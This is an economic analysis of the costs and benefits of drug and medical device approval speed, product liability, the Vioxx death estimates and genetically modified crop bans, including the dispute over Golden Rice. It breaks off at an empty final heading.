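Tomas Philipson, a former acting chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, made the largest recent estimate in *The Multi-Trillion Dollar Opportunity in Reforming the FDA*, a report for the free-market advocacy group Unleash Prosperity. Philipson (2026), in *The FDA’s New Leaders Can Unleash Innovation*, writes that getting drugs and medical devices to patients one year sooner would be worth about $10 trillion, and six years sooner $49 trillion. The Daily Signal's *The Trump Administration’s Best Healthcare Idea Isn’t the One Getting Attention* (2026) gives the report's range as $4 trillion to $61 trillion. Philipson told Fox Business, in *The overlooked reason why new drugs take so long*, that development takes about a decade, most of it spent on effectiveness trials. His proposals include wider use of control groups drawn from outside the trial and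 more collection of evidence after launch (Unleash Prosperity, *Trump Can Win the Race To Cure Deadly Diseases*, 2026).

The estimate in the trillions depends on Philipson's assumption that consumers' gains from medical products are about fifteen times the price. On a straight-line demand curve, a multiplier that large would require a price elasticity of about 0.03, meaning that a 10 per cent rise in price reduced purchases by only 0.3 per cent. Insured patients might behave that way, but their purchases would then be a poor measure of what a drug is worth to them. The multiplier makes more sense as a direct valuation of longer and healthier lives.

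Philipson's multiplier also describes products that have already passed effectiveness tests. Of the drugs that large American companies began testing in people in the mid-1960s, fewer than one in ten had reached the market by 1974. If quicker methods identify the same successful drugs earlier, much of the gain he estimates could be real. If they also let through drugs that longer trials would have rejected, the average benefit falls and some patients pay for treatments that do nothing. The multiplier doesn't show which would happen.

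### Deterrence by lawsuit

Companies can also abandon products because they fear being sued, even when no regulator stops them. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) studies a case from medical implants. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990, and its patients sued DuPont, a far richer company that had supplied the polymer. Silicone suppliers faced similar lawsuits over breast implants. Large chemical companies earned little from implants of any kind, and many stopped selling materials to implant makers.

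Galasso and Luo compared patents on implants, excluding jaw and breast implants, with patents on other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36 per cent relative to patenting of other devices. American companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere, so a drop in demand from patients is unlikely to explain the decline. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the devices, and patenting began to recover four to five years later.

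The two economists estimate that the lost devices were worth at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting the injuries some of them might have caused. They also warn against generalising, because the two earlier large studies they found, one of them their own, concluded that greater liability raises research or patenting on average. They suggest this is partly because liability rewards safer designs. Galasso and Luo later found in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* that lawsuits did not slow companies' patenting and appeared to push them towards safer devices.

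The implant suppliers were unusual because they faced large, unpredictable claims over products they had not designed, in a market they could leave with little loss. Galasso and Luo expect the same problem wherever many small companies depend on a few large suppliers of a general-purpose input, and they name artificial intelligence and robotics as likely examples.

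## What faster drug approval gained and what harm it let through

Thirty years after Congress tightened drug approval, it tried to speed it up. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their applications. In return, the agency agreed to finish 90 per cent of reviews within six months for "priority" drugs, which seem to offer a real advance on existing treatments, and within twelve months for the rest, later cut to ten. Companies still had to prove that their drugs were safe and effective. The 1992 law mainly changed how long they waited for a decision, whereas the 1962 amendments that Peltzman studied had also changed the proof required.

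The FDA can meet the deadline by approving a drug, refusing it, or listing problems for the company to fix. The fee for a full application began at $100,000 and reached $573,500 by 2004. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, fees supplied 42.5 per cent of the drug centre's budget in 2006, and much of the growth in staff went into shortening reviews. *Blocking Breakthroughs* (2026), an attack on the agency by the campaign group Taxpayers Protection Alliance, puts fees at about 70 per cent of the FDA's spending on human drugs in 2025.

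Grabowski and Wang, in *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, report that the average review time fell from 24.2 months in 1992 to 14.2 months in 2002. Reviews had already been getting shorter before the law passed. By the best estimate they found, the law accounted for about two-thirds of the drop, or roughly seven months.

### What the saved months were worth

Philipson and colleagues first modelled approval times for 662 drugs submitted between 1979 and 2002. Before the law, times were falling by about 1.7 per cent a year. The decline accelerated to 9 or 10 per cent a year in the law's first five years, then slowed to about 5 per cent. They removed the extra decline from the model to estimate when each drug would have arrived without the law.

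They had sales data for 284 of the drugs. For each, they projected fifteen years of sales under patent, moved those sales later by the estimated delay, and calculated how much this would have reduced their value in 1992. They took a fifth of sales as the cost of production and counted the rest as the company's gain. They estimated consumer surplus in two cases. In the first, demand is a straight line and the company charges everyone the same price, so buyers gain half as much as the company does until the patent expires, and more once generic competitors bring prices down. In the second, the company captures the whole gain until the patent expires.

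The published version of *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) values faster approval at $7 billion to $11 billion for companies and $7 billion to $20 billion for consumers, or $14 billion to $31 billion in total. The working paper's estimates amount to about 1.2 per cent of the drugs' total value. At the 3 per cent discount rate used in those estimates, that equals the gain from receiving the same benefits about five months sooner.

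The economists also estimated the gain as 180,000 to 310,000 life-years in the working paper and 140,000 to 310,000 in the published article. They calculated these figures by dividing the dollar gains by $100,000, the lower of the two values they considered for a life-year, not by counting patients who had lived longer. At the higher value, $300,000, the working paper's range falls to 60,000 to 103,000.

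The economists did count deaths when they estimated the harm. Nine drugs that companies submitted under the law later came off the market for safety reasons. The economists assumed that without the law the FDA would never have approved any of them, and that the drugs had helped nobody. They added up the deaths reported for these drugs in the FDA's database of suspected side effects and estimated how long each patient would otherwise have lived. The total was 3,252 deaths and about 56,000 lost life-years, which they called an "extreme upper bound".

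The assumption about blame was generous, but the count of deaths was poor because doctors, patients and companies report only the harms they suspect a drug caused. A doctor whose 70-year-old patient has a heart attack may not suspect the patient's painkiller. The FDA warns against using the database of these reports to calculate how often a drug does harm.

### Counting the deaths from Vioxx

The painkiller was Vioxx (rofecoxib), which Merck began selling for arthritis in 1999 and withdrew in September 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. The voluntary reports included 1,349 deaths attributed to it.

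Graham, Campen and colleagues (2005), in *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death*, reached a very different total, estimating between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They studied 1.4 million Californians who had filled prescriptions for Vioxx or similar painkillers, and compared the 8,143 who had a heart attack or died suddenly of heart disease with patients of the same age and sex who had not. The odds of serious heart disease were 1.59 times as high for patients taking Vioxx as for those taking celecoxib, its main rival. For the national estimate, they used two of Merck's own trials, which implied that Vioxx doubled the risk of a heart attack at ordinary doses and multiplied it by five at high ones. They then applied those risks to the 107 million Vioxx prescriptions that American pharmacies had filled.

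A recalculation published in 2024 used this estimate instead of the voluntary reports and otherwise kept Philipson's method. It assumed that 44 per cent of the cases were fatal, a national average that Graham and colleagues had mentioned, which gives at least 38,720 deaths. Philipson and colleagues had assumed that each victim lost 16.2 years, so the loss from this single drug is 627,264 life-years.

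| Vioxx only | Voluntary reports | Graham, low | Graham, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1,349 | 38,720 | 61,600 |
| Life-years lost | 21,815 | 627,264 | 997,920 |
| Cost at $100,000 a life-year, discounted at 9 per cent | $1 billion | $32 billion | $51 billion |
| Cost at $300,000 a life-year, discounted at 3 per cent | $5 billion | $146 billion | $232 billion |

If one mistaken approval caused $32 billion of harm, that harm exceeded the highest estimate of what faster approval gained in a decade, $31 billion, by $1 billion. If it caused $232 billion, the net loss was $201 billion.

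The number of deaths is much less certain than a figure like 38,720 suggests. Sandra Kweder, an FDA official, said of the estimate, "These are not real deaths", meaning they came from a model and its assumptions. One assumption is the fatality rate. In Graham's own Californian data, 27 per cent of the cases were fatal, and Graham told reporters that up to 40 per cent might have been, according to HealthDay's *Study Blames Vioxx for Up to 140,000 Cases of Heart Disease* (2005). At 27 per cent, the low estimate falls to about 24,000 deaths and $20 billion, and the law shows a net gain of up to $11 billion.

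The estimated death toll also depends on how much Vioxx raised the risk. Among the Californians, ordinary doses raised the odds of serious heart disease by 47 per cent compared with celecoxib, and high doses by 258 per cent. The trials had implied increases of 100 and 400 per cent. Using the Californian odds would cut the number of extra cases by nearly half. Using the lower fatality rate as well would put the toll at roughly 13,000 to 21,000 deaths, at a cost of between $11 billion and $79 billion. The Californian figures are uncertain, though, because only ten of the patients who fell ill were on high doses.

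Each victim may also have lost fewer than 16.2 years. *The trade-off between cardiovascular and gastrointestinal effects of rofecoxib* (2005) found that doctors had often chosen Vioxx, which was supposed to be gentler on the stomach, for older patients who already had a high risk of heart disease. These patients would probably have died sooner than others their age even without the drug. But the recalculation leaves out the harm from heart attacks that patients survived and from the other eight withdrawn drugs.

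So the law may have done more good than harm, or more harm than good, depending on reasonable choices among these numbers. But even the lowest estimate of the toll is about ten times the voluntary count, so the 56,000 life-years can't be an upper bound on the harm.

Both calculations also measure benefits and harms differently. Philipson and colleagues valued the benefits of drugs by what buyers paid, and the harm by the value of the years of life lost. Raising the value of a life-year from $100,000 to $300,000 therefore triples the harm without changing the benefit. A $10,000 drug that gives a patient another year of life would count as a benefit of roughly $10,000, but a drug that takes away a year would count as a harm of $100,000 or more. If the good drugs lengthened many lives, the comparison is biased against faster approval. Correcting this would require estimating, for each drug,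 how much longer patients lived because the law gave them access sooner.

### Would the old system have stopped Vioxx?

The net loss also depends on attributing every Vioxx death to the 1992 law, and nobody knows what the FDA would have done without it. Merck applied for approval in November 1998 and received it the following year. If a slower agency had approved Vioxx seven months later and Merck had still withdrawn it in 2004, the drug would have been on sale for about a ninth less time, and only about a ninth of the deaths would be attributable to the law.

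In a large trial published in 2000, patients on high-dose Vioxx had five times as many heart attacks as patients on naproxen, an older painkiller. If a longer delay had kept Vioxx under review until then, the FDA might have refused to approve it or required a strong warning. But a seven-month delay would probably have ended before the results appeared.

Merck kept selling Vioxx for almost four years after the trial. Some of the drug's defenders thought naproxen might protect the heart, which would have made Vioxx look worse than it was, but Graham and colleagues found no such protection. Most of the deaths seem to have had more to do with the slow response to evidence that emerged after approval than with the speed of the FDA's approval.

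### Do fast reviews miss more dangers?

One notorious drug can't show whether fast reviews are generally worse, and counting withdrawals doesn't help much either. Philipson and colleagues found that the withdrawal rate for new drugs was 2 to 3 per cent both before and after the law, but they acknowledged that withdrawals were too rare to reveal much of a difference. A count also gives Vioxx the same weight as a drug that hardly anyone took.

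Olson (2008), in *The risk we bear*, instead counted serious reactions reported in the first two years after approval for 310 drugs the FDA approved between 1990 and 2001. She adjusted for how widely doctors used each drug, how novel it was and how ill its patients were. Reviews ten months shorter were associated with 12 per cent more serious reactions and 11 per cent more deaths, according to *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a summary by AHRQ, the federal agency that helped fund her work. After she adjusted for review speed, the fees themselves made little difference.

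Grabowski and Wang counted adverse reactions to drugs launched between 1992 and 2002 and found no link with the length of the review. They had expected that the effect could go either way, because deadlines might push reviewers to take chances, but the fees also paid for more reviewers, and companies were testing new drugs on more patients than before. Even the largest trials usually enrol only a few thousand people, so they tend to miss side effects that affect fewer than one patient in a thousand, and a longer review of the same trials wouldn't find them.

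Both studies used voluntary reports, which failed badly for Vioxx. Underreporting is less of a problem here because the researchers were comparing drugs with one another, so it would mislead them only if its rate differed between fast and slow reviews. The rate could differ, since doctors may watch a novel drug more closely.

The studies agree that drugs sold abroad for longer before reaching Americans produced fewer serious reactions in the United States. This may matter more than how long the FDA spends reviewing a drug. American regulators and doctors had been learning from foreign patients, and they lost that advantage as the drug lag disappeared. Grabowski and Wang treat time on sale abroad as a separate influence from review time, but a faster review brings the American launch forward, so some of the harm attributed to less foreign experience may be due to faster review. The net harm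 worldwide is smaller than the harm to Americans, because some country's patients have to take a new drug first. If Americans wait, patients in countries such as France or Britain face the risk instead.

### Approvals just before the deadline

Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who had studied the FDA's fear of visible mistakes, suspected that reviewers hurried to finish as a deadline approached, and that the drugs they approved in the last weeks would cause more trouble later. In March 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported that 14 per cent of drugs approved close to a deadline were later withdrawn for safety reasons or given a new "black box" warning, the FDA's strongest, compared with 3 per cent of other drugs.

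The FDA checked the data and found mistakes. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five warnings but replied that the FDA's own records had missed "a whole bunch". The corrected rates were 15 per cent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 per cent of 226 others. This threefold gap was smaller than the original, which was nearly fivefold, and it rested on about two dozen drugs, so reclassifying a handful of warnings could change it noticeably.

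*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) revisited the question with more data and first showed that the deadlines had changed when the agency approved drugs. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, the approval rate in the sixth month was about eight times the rate in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had dropped to a twelfth of its peak. Approvals had not bunched this way before 1992. When Congress moved the deadline for ordinary drugs from twelve months to ten, the bunching moved with it.

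They then followed 337 drugs submitted after the law. Those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons. The researchers adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. They suspect that reviewers under pressure cut short the last stage of review, when the agency settles a drug's label and decides how to warn doctors about its risks.

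Difficult drugs may take longer to review, so that more of them are still waiting when the deadline nears. That would explain some of the gap, but the comparison group, which included drugs approved late, should also contain difficult drugs. The bunching that follows the deadline from month to month is harder to explain this way. Carpenter and colleagues also compared approvals made just before a deadline with those from the comparable period under the old system, and the result supported their main finding. The evidence that deadlines caused some bad decisions is therefore fairly good, but it doesn't show that the 1992 law made drugs more dangerous overall, because both comparisons concern only drugs approved close to a deadline. Wolfe (2014), a critic of the fees, cites a study that did find more black box warnings and withdrawals after the approval process changed, though the drugs had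 also changed by then.

If the harm comes from a hard deadline, the FDA could prevent some of it and still approve drugs almost as quickly by letting reviewers extend difficult cases without risking the agency's budget. Grabowski and Wang would also spend some of the fees on monitoring drugs after launch, which might have ended the Vioxx disaster sooner.

### How strong should the proof be?

The 1992 law did not change the standard of proof. Trials are usually designed so that an ineffective drug has at most a 2.5 per cent chance of passing, whether the disease is hay fever or pancreatic cancer. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (2019), Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat asked what limit would do patients the least harm.

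A regulator can make two mistakes about whether a drug works, and the expected harm is the sum of what they cost:

*expected harm = P(useless) × α × C₁ + P(works) × β × C₂*

Here α is the chance that a useless drug passes the trial, and β is the chance that a good one fails. C₁ is the harm from approving a useless drug, mainly its side effects, and C₂ is the harm from leaving patients without a good one. For a trial of a given size, a looser standard raises α and lowers β. The standard is best when loosening it further would add more harm by letting useless drugs through than it would prevent by letting good ones through.

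The best standard for approving drugs depends heavily on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose that half of all drugs tested work, and that a trial at the usual standard passes 2.5 per cent of useless drugs (this share is α) and 90 per cent of good ones. That standard is best only if approving a useless drug does three times as much harm as rejecting a good one. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the best α is about 5 per cent. If rejecting a good drug is ten times as harmful as approving a useless one, the best α is about 18 per cent.

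Isakov and colleagues took the severity of each disease from national data on death and disability. They also let the size of the trial vary, since a larger trial gives better evidence but exposes more patients to an unproven drug. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and had no good treatment, the best α was between 23.9 and 27.8 per cent, about ten times the conventional figure. For prostate cancer, which is much less deadly, it was 1.2 to 1.5 per cent, stricter than the convention. On this account the FDA is too cautious for some diseases and too lax for others, which would explain why both sides of the debate can point to real victims.

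The result depends on how many drugs work. In the simple case above, if only one drug in ten works, the best α falls from 18 per cent to under 6 per cent, even though rejecting a good drug is still ten times worse. A looser standard could also attract weaker drugs and so lower the proportion that work. The FDA already makes some allowance for severity. For example, it approves certain drugs for grave illnesses on early signs of benefit and asks for further trials later.

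The formula would not have screened out Vioxx, because the drug did relieve pain. Its danger was a side effect that the trials before approval had not established. But the same reasoning applies to safety evidence. Arthritis is rarely fatal and patients had other painkillers, so waiting for a larger safety trial would have done them little harm compared with the risk of the side effect.

### Medical devices

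The FDA comes closer to matching proof to risk when it regulates medical devices, which it sorts into three classes. Makers of most class I devices, such as bandages, can sell them without any review. For class II, a maker usually has to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Class III, which includes many implants, needs full premarket approval with evidence of safety and effectiveness. The agency sometimes moves a type of device down a class, and economists can compare what happens next with what happens to similar devices that weren't moved.

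*Regulating the Innovators*, by Parker Rogers, examines what happened after the FDA relaxed its rules for some types of medical device. Companies brought out more and better new products of those types than in the comparison groups, and the increase was strongest among small and inexperienced firms. More companies entered the market, and the medical procedures that used the devices became cheaper. Critics of strict drug approval would predict these gains, but they might not have predicted that rates of death and serious injury did not measurably rise, and fell for some types of device.

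Rogers attributes this to companies becoming easier to sue. Full premarket approval protects a manufacturer from many lawsuits under state law, because the federal government has already accepted the design. A company that loses this protection when its device moves to a lower regulatory class has more reason to make the device safe. This fits Galasso and Luo's finding that liability can lead companies to design safer products, although the implant suppliers they studied left the market.

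The FDA chose which devices to relax the rules for, presumably picking those that had given it little cause for worry over years of use. The results are therefore better evidence about reviewing old rules than about leaving a new kind of device unregulated from the start. They also depend on injured patients being able to trace the harm to a product and find a company worth suing.

Regulation can slow the first maker of a new device more than its imitators. In *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty* (2017), Ariel Stern found that the first company to seek approval for a new kind of high-risk device waited 7.2 months (34 per cent) longer than the companies that followed it. She estimated that this delay adds at least 7 per cent to the cost of bringing such a device to market. Small firms were less likely to go first, perhaps because they had less money to cover a long wait.

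Stern found that how novel a device was had little to do with how long its approval took, which suggests that pioneers did not wait longer mainly because new technology is harder to understand. Approval times fell when the FDA published objective guidelines on the evidence it wanted for a given kind of device. Pioneers had apparently been waiting while the agency worked out what evidence to ask for, and the agency could shorten that wait without accepting weaker proof.

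## What slow approvals and bans on genetically modified crops cost

Many governments have kept out genetically modified (GM) crops for a generation, whereas regulators rarely keep a good medicine off the market permanently. American farmers began planting GM crops widely in 1996, but most countries still effectively ban their cultivation, although some allow imports. Economists can estimate what these bans cost with less guesswork than Peltzman needed for drugs that nobody developed, because the same seeds were legal in some countries and illegal in others.

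Scientists make a GM crop by inserting a gene, often from another species, into a plant's DNA. Almost all GM crops that farmers grow have one or both of two traits. Herbicide-tolerant plants survive the weedkiller glyphosate, so a farmer can spray the whole field and kill only the weeds. Bt plants, named after the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*, make a toxin that kills certain insect larvae.

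### How Europe's caution spread

In 1986 the United States decided to regulate GM crops under laws it already had. The Department of Agriculture checks whether a new plant could become a pest, the EPA reviews any insecticide the plant produces, and the FDA discusses food safety with the company. The FDA consultation is voluntary, but companies routinely take part.

In the EU, breeders have to show that any new variety is distinct, uniform and stable. A GM variety also needs authorisation under separate laws, passed in 2001 and 2003, that require field trials and a detailed risk assessment. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2024) reports that authorisation typically takes many years and often costs several tens of millions of euros, which in effect limits the market to large multinationals. After the risk assessment, national governments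 vote on the crop, and since 2015 each has been able to ban farmers from growing an authorised crop in its territory.

Between 1998 and 2004 the EU authorised no new GM crops. Several governments had announced that they would block approvals until the EU had stricter rules, although no law imposed this moratorium. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that the EU had unduly delayed approvals.

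European farmers had wanted GM seeds as much as American farmers did. Hansen and Wingender (2023), in *National and Global Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops*, attribute the bans mainly to public opposition when governments first had to decide. GM crops reached Europe during the mad cow disease scandal, and the slow approval process gave campaigners time to organise. In South America, Bolivia and Colombia let companies run field trials and risk assessments at the same time, and approved GM crops before the opposition arrived from Europe. Peru required them to be done one after the other, and the attempt to introduce the crops there failed. Few countries have reversed their decisions since, so a delay of a few years could lead to a ban that lasts decades.

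Trade spread the effects of these restrictions to other countries. Mexico permitted GM soybeans in 2012 but withdrew the permission almost at once because its honey producers feared losing their European customers. Many African governments also ban GM crops to protect exports to Europe. Even in the United States, a herbicide-tolerant wheat was never sold because of worries about export markets, according to *Public Concerns, Farm-Level Performance, and the GM Crop Debate* (Barbosa, Zurita and colleagues, 2026). Hansen and Wingender count only 29 countries that allow commercial cultivation and another 42 that allow only imports.

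### Measuring the lost harvests

Comparing yields before and after a country approves GM seed would mix the effect of the seed with the effects of weather, fertiliser and better roads. Hansen and Wingender therefore used two control groups. GM cotton, maize, soybeans and rapeseed went on sale in 1996, so the first group was wheat and rice, which had no commercial GM varieties. The second was the many countries that banned all four GM crops.

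Suppose that after approval a country's cotton yields rise by 45 per cent and its wheat yields by 20 per cent. The gap of 25 points excludes anything that helped both crops equally. But cotton may have been improving faster than wheat everywhere, for reasons unrelated to GM seed. If the gap in countries with a ban is 5 points, the estimated effect of approval is the remaining 20 points. Economists call this a triple-differences design because it compares years, crops and countries.

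The real data covered 60 field crops in 120 countries from 1986 to 2019. Before approval, yields of the four crops had followed the same trend in approving countries as elsewhere, which makes the comparison more believable. Ten years after approval, average yields were about 40 per cent higher than they would have been without it, and farmers had switched about 80 per cent of the crop to GM varieties.

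This average covers large differences between countries. The estimates imply that GM maize would raise yields by 64 per cent over ten years in a country as warm and poor as India, while in one like the United States only cotton yields would rise. Neither trait makes a plant grow better in a field free of weeds and insects, so yields rise most for farmers who were losing a lot to pests. American farmers still buy the seeds because they make pest control cheaper.

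Hansen and Wingender then estimated how world harvests in 2019 would have differed if there had been no GM varieties, and if every ban had ended ten years earlier.

| | Change in output without GM varieties | Change in output without bans |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton | −33 per cent | +13 per cent |
| Maize | −7 per cent | +28 per cent |
| Rapeseed | −2 per cent | +26 per cent |
| Soybeans | −5 per cent | +4 per cent |

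Cotton has realised most of its potential gain from genetic modification because it isn't grown for food and growers can export the fibre without special permission. GM varieties added about $39 billion to the value of the 2019 harvest, but bans prevented a further gain of $69 billion, so the world got only about a third of what was possible. Without GM crops, the world would have needed 3.4 per cent more cropland to grow the same amount, an area about the size of Spain.

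The $39 billion figure is more reliable because it covers countries that grew the crops. Much of the $69 billion comes from sub-Saharan Africa, where few governments have allowed GM crops. Too few countries had approved them for the economists to estimate separately how climate and income change the effect on each crop, so they assumed the same pattern for all four. The predicted gains for African maize are therefore based partly on experience with cotton. The estimates would also be biased if governments that approved a GM crop had started helping that crop in other ways at the same time.

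### Lower prices and higher profits

Both sums also value the extra harvest at existing prices. If the world grew 28 per cent more maize, the price would fall and farmers would plant less of it. Barbosa, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The General Equilibrium Effect of Genetically Modified Crops and Trade Policies*, allow for this with a model of world trade in which farmers choose what to grow and how. They fitted the model to a world without GM crops, then made GM seed available everywhere. Potential maize yields rose by 39 to 46 per cent, depending on how modern the farm was, but maize output rose by only 1.2 per cent. Presumably people buy little more maize when it gets slightly cheaper, so farmers move land and labour to other crops. Soybean output rose by 14 per cent and cotton by 11 per cent, while average crop prices fell by 1.3 per cent.

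Consumers gained overall, but some farmers lost. Farm wages rose 0.9 per cent worldwide but fell 2.6 per cent in Brazil. These results are preliminary, and the model leaves out animal feed, which uses much of the world's maize and soy. The economists had not yet simulated the actual bans, so their results can't be used to check the $69 billion figure.

Studies of individual farms are consistent with the national figures. Klümper and Qaim's survey of farm studies and field trials, cited by Barbosa and Han's team, found that GM crops raised yields by 22 per cent and farmers' profits by 68 per cent on average. The 2026 review by Barbosa and colleagues estimates that insect resistance raises yields by about 10 per cent for maize and 25 per cent for cotton, and cuts pesticide applications on cotton by about half. The evidence for soybeans is mixed, and some studies find no yield gain.

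The consultant Graham Brookes, who has received research funding from seed companies, estimated that GM crops had raised farm incomes by a total of $261 billion by 2020. That averages about $10 billion a year, which is well below Hansen and Wingender's figure for 2019 despite the industry funding. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Brookes counted income after costs and included the early years, when few farmers had the seeds.

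### Golden Rice

While most GM crops save farmers money, the inventors of Golden Rice hoped to save children's lives. They added two genes that make the rice grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Children who lack the vitamin can go blind and are more likely to die of infections such as measles. The inventors had a prototype in 1999 and planned to provide the technology free, but by early 2014 no country had approved the rice for cultivation.

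That year Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, asked how much harm the Indian government must have feared from the rice to justify the wait. They worked backwards from the delay:

1. Starting in 2002, the health benefits would have been worth about $2.78 billion in total, and the costs of promoting the rice and maintaining the varieties about $20 million. The net gain is $2.76 billion.
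2. A government that waits learns at some point, after ten years on average, whether its fears are justified. Wesseler and Zilberman gave this a 50 per cent chance of being a false alarm, after which the government would approve the rice. At a 3 per cent discount rate, waiting is worth $1.07 billion.
3. Approving immediately is worth $2.76 billion minus the feared harm. Waiting is better only if that harm exceeds the difference between the two values, which is $1.70 billion.
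4. Spread over ten years, $1.70 billion comes to about $199 million a year.

The $199 million a year is the smallest feared harm that would make the delay rational, not the cost of the delay itself. It depends heavily on the assumed chance of a false alarm. By the same formula, a 90 per cent chance gives about $99 million a year and a 10 per cent chance about $299 million.

In the same model, ten years of delay lost benefits worth $707 million, or about 1.4 million healthy years of life (about 2 million without discounting). The lost years include those lived with a disability, such as blindness, as well as those lost to early death. The dollar figure is low because the economists valued each healthy year at only $500. They also made the estimate more cautious by using the more pessimistic of two published scenarios for the rice's effects.

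Wesseler and Zilberman were much less cautious about the starting date, assuming that Indian farmers could have had the rice in 2002. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the rice researcher Dominic Glover dispute this in *Disembedding grain* (2016), arguing that the main obstacle was breeding. Scientists had put the new genes into a few types of rice, and breeders then had trouble moving them into varieties that grew well on farms in the Philippines, the only place where release was in prospect. The early rice was also nutritionally weak. Different versions contain between 1.6 and 35 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram, and scientists did not publish the much richer second generation until 2005.

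Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) replied in *Golden Rice* that 2002 was the year experienced breeders had expected, and that regulation had itself slowed the breeding. Regulators approve one "event" at a time, meaning one insertion of the genes at a particular place in the plant's DNA. Testing many events in many varieties at once would have improved the chance of success, but regulation made this very expensive. Developers therefore had to choose an event early and cross it into one local variety after another. Wesseler and Zilberman also defended their use of India, where vitamin A deficiency was severe and domestic opposition had kept the rice from being considered at all.

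This is a good answer to the claim that breeding problems clear the regulators of blame, but it doesn't justify the date. Breeders would have needed several years to produce good Indian varieties under any rules, and if they could have finished in 2008, the undiscounted loss by 2012 falls from about 2 million healthy years to about 800,000. The inference about the government's fears is weaker still, because if nobody had a finished seed for India to approve, the lack of approval shows very little about what the government thought the rice would cost.

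Approval alone wouldn't have got the rice to the children who needed it, either. *Golden Rice and technology adoption theory* (Glover, Kim and Stone, 2020) points out that many families at risk don't grow rice, or are unlikely to plant varieties with the new genes. Stone and Glover's research with more than 115 farmers in a major rice-growing region found no clear route from the seed company to poor children, according to WashU's *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers*. Vitamin A supplements and better diets can also reduce the deficiency, and had already done so in the Philippines. Wesseler and Zilberman reply that these alternatives have not solved the problem in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa and tend to cost more. They cite an estimate for India of between $3 and $19 for each healthy year that Golden Rice would save. At that price, it would be worth trying even if it reached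 only a fraction of the children who need it.

### Approval and reversal in the Philippines

The Philippines issued a permit to grow Golden Rice commercially in July 2021. The following year, a group of farmers, scientists and campaigners asked the Supreme Court for a writ of kalikasan, a remedy that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment. The Supreme Court sent the case to the Court of Appeals, which ruled against the rice on 17 April 2024. It ordered the government's rice institute, PhilRice, to stop growing and testing Golden Rice until it had settled all safety, health and legal questions, according to the Philippine News Agency's *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant*. PhilRice said the decision revoked the 2021 permit and also stopped work on a GM aubergine. The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, reported that the court limited its order to those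 two crops in August, after the campaigners themselves asked for a change.

PhilRice has asked the Supreme Court to overturn the ruling, and there was no sign of a decision by late 2026. Meanwhile, the country's regulators have kept approving other GM crops. In April 2026 they cleared a rice with extra iron and zinc for commercial growing (ISAAA, *The Future of Food and Law II*, 2026). ISAAA promotes biotech crops and works with seed companies. According to the same article, ISAAA and an industry association held a workshop on the subject in autumn 2026 for Philippine judges, including representatives of the Supreme Court.

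The Philippine delay since 2024 is easier to attribute to regulation than the Indian one, because a court revoked a permit that had already been granted. But nobody has yet shown how many Filipino children would have eaten the rice.

### What people feared and what happened

The most common fear was that GM food would make people ill. Americans have eaten it for three decades, and scientific reviews have found no harm to human health from the approved crops. Wesseler and Zilberman note that closer examination did not support the studies reporting harm in rats. A separate dispute, over the weedkiller glyphosate, mostly concerns people who handle it. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classed glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic" in 2015, while the EPA considers it unlikely to cause cancer.

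Ecologists worried that the added genes would spread into wild plants. Some have spread, and GM rapeseed grows along roadsides in North Dakota. But in 2016 the National Academies found no case in which genes from a GM crop had harmed a wild relative. Accidental mixing of GM and conventional crops has done more damage, by disrupting trade. In 2006 traces of an unapproved GM rice turned up in American supplies, and importers turned shipments away. Bayer, which made the rice, later agreed to pay farmers up to $750 million. Part of that loss occurred only because other countries restricted the rice.

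Resistant weeds have been the most widespread real harm. American farmers sprayed glyphosate on the same fields year after year, and the weeds that survived it multiplied. The review by Barbosa and colleagues cites studies of American maize and soybeans in which some early environmental benefits faded as those weeds spread. Companies responded with crops that tolerate older weedkillers, including dicamba, which can drift onto neighbouring fields. A University of Missouri weed scientist estimated that dicamba damaged 3.6 million acres of soybeans in 2017. Allowing farmers to spray it on these crops before anyone had solved the drift problem was arguably a mistake, even if allowing GM crops in general was not.

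Insects also adapted to Bt crops. The EPA had expected this and required American farmers to plant some ordinary crops as refuges. Insects from the refuges stay vulnerable to Bt, and when they mate with the rare resistant survivors, most of the offspring are vulnerable too. The pink bollworm became resistant in India, where few cotton growers planted refuges, but farmers in the American south-west eliminated it by combining Bt cotton with refuges and releases of sterile moths.

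Critics also blamed GM soybeans for land clearing in South America. Cropland expanded after countries approved them, but Hansen and Wingender could not distinguish the expansion from a trend that had started earlier. They point to soaring Chinese demand as a likely cause. Elsewhere, higher yields reduced the amount of land needed for crops.

The worst predictions have not come true, and the real harms developed slowly enough for regulators to respond. Refuges and limits on spraying address those harms more directly than a ban on the seeds. This judgement relies on hindsight that European officials lacked in 1998, when they had only two years of American harvests to judge from.

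### Weighing both errors

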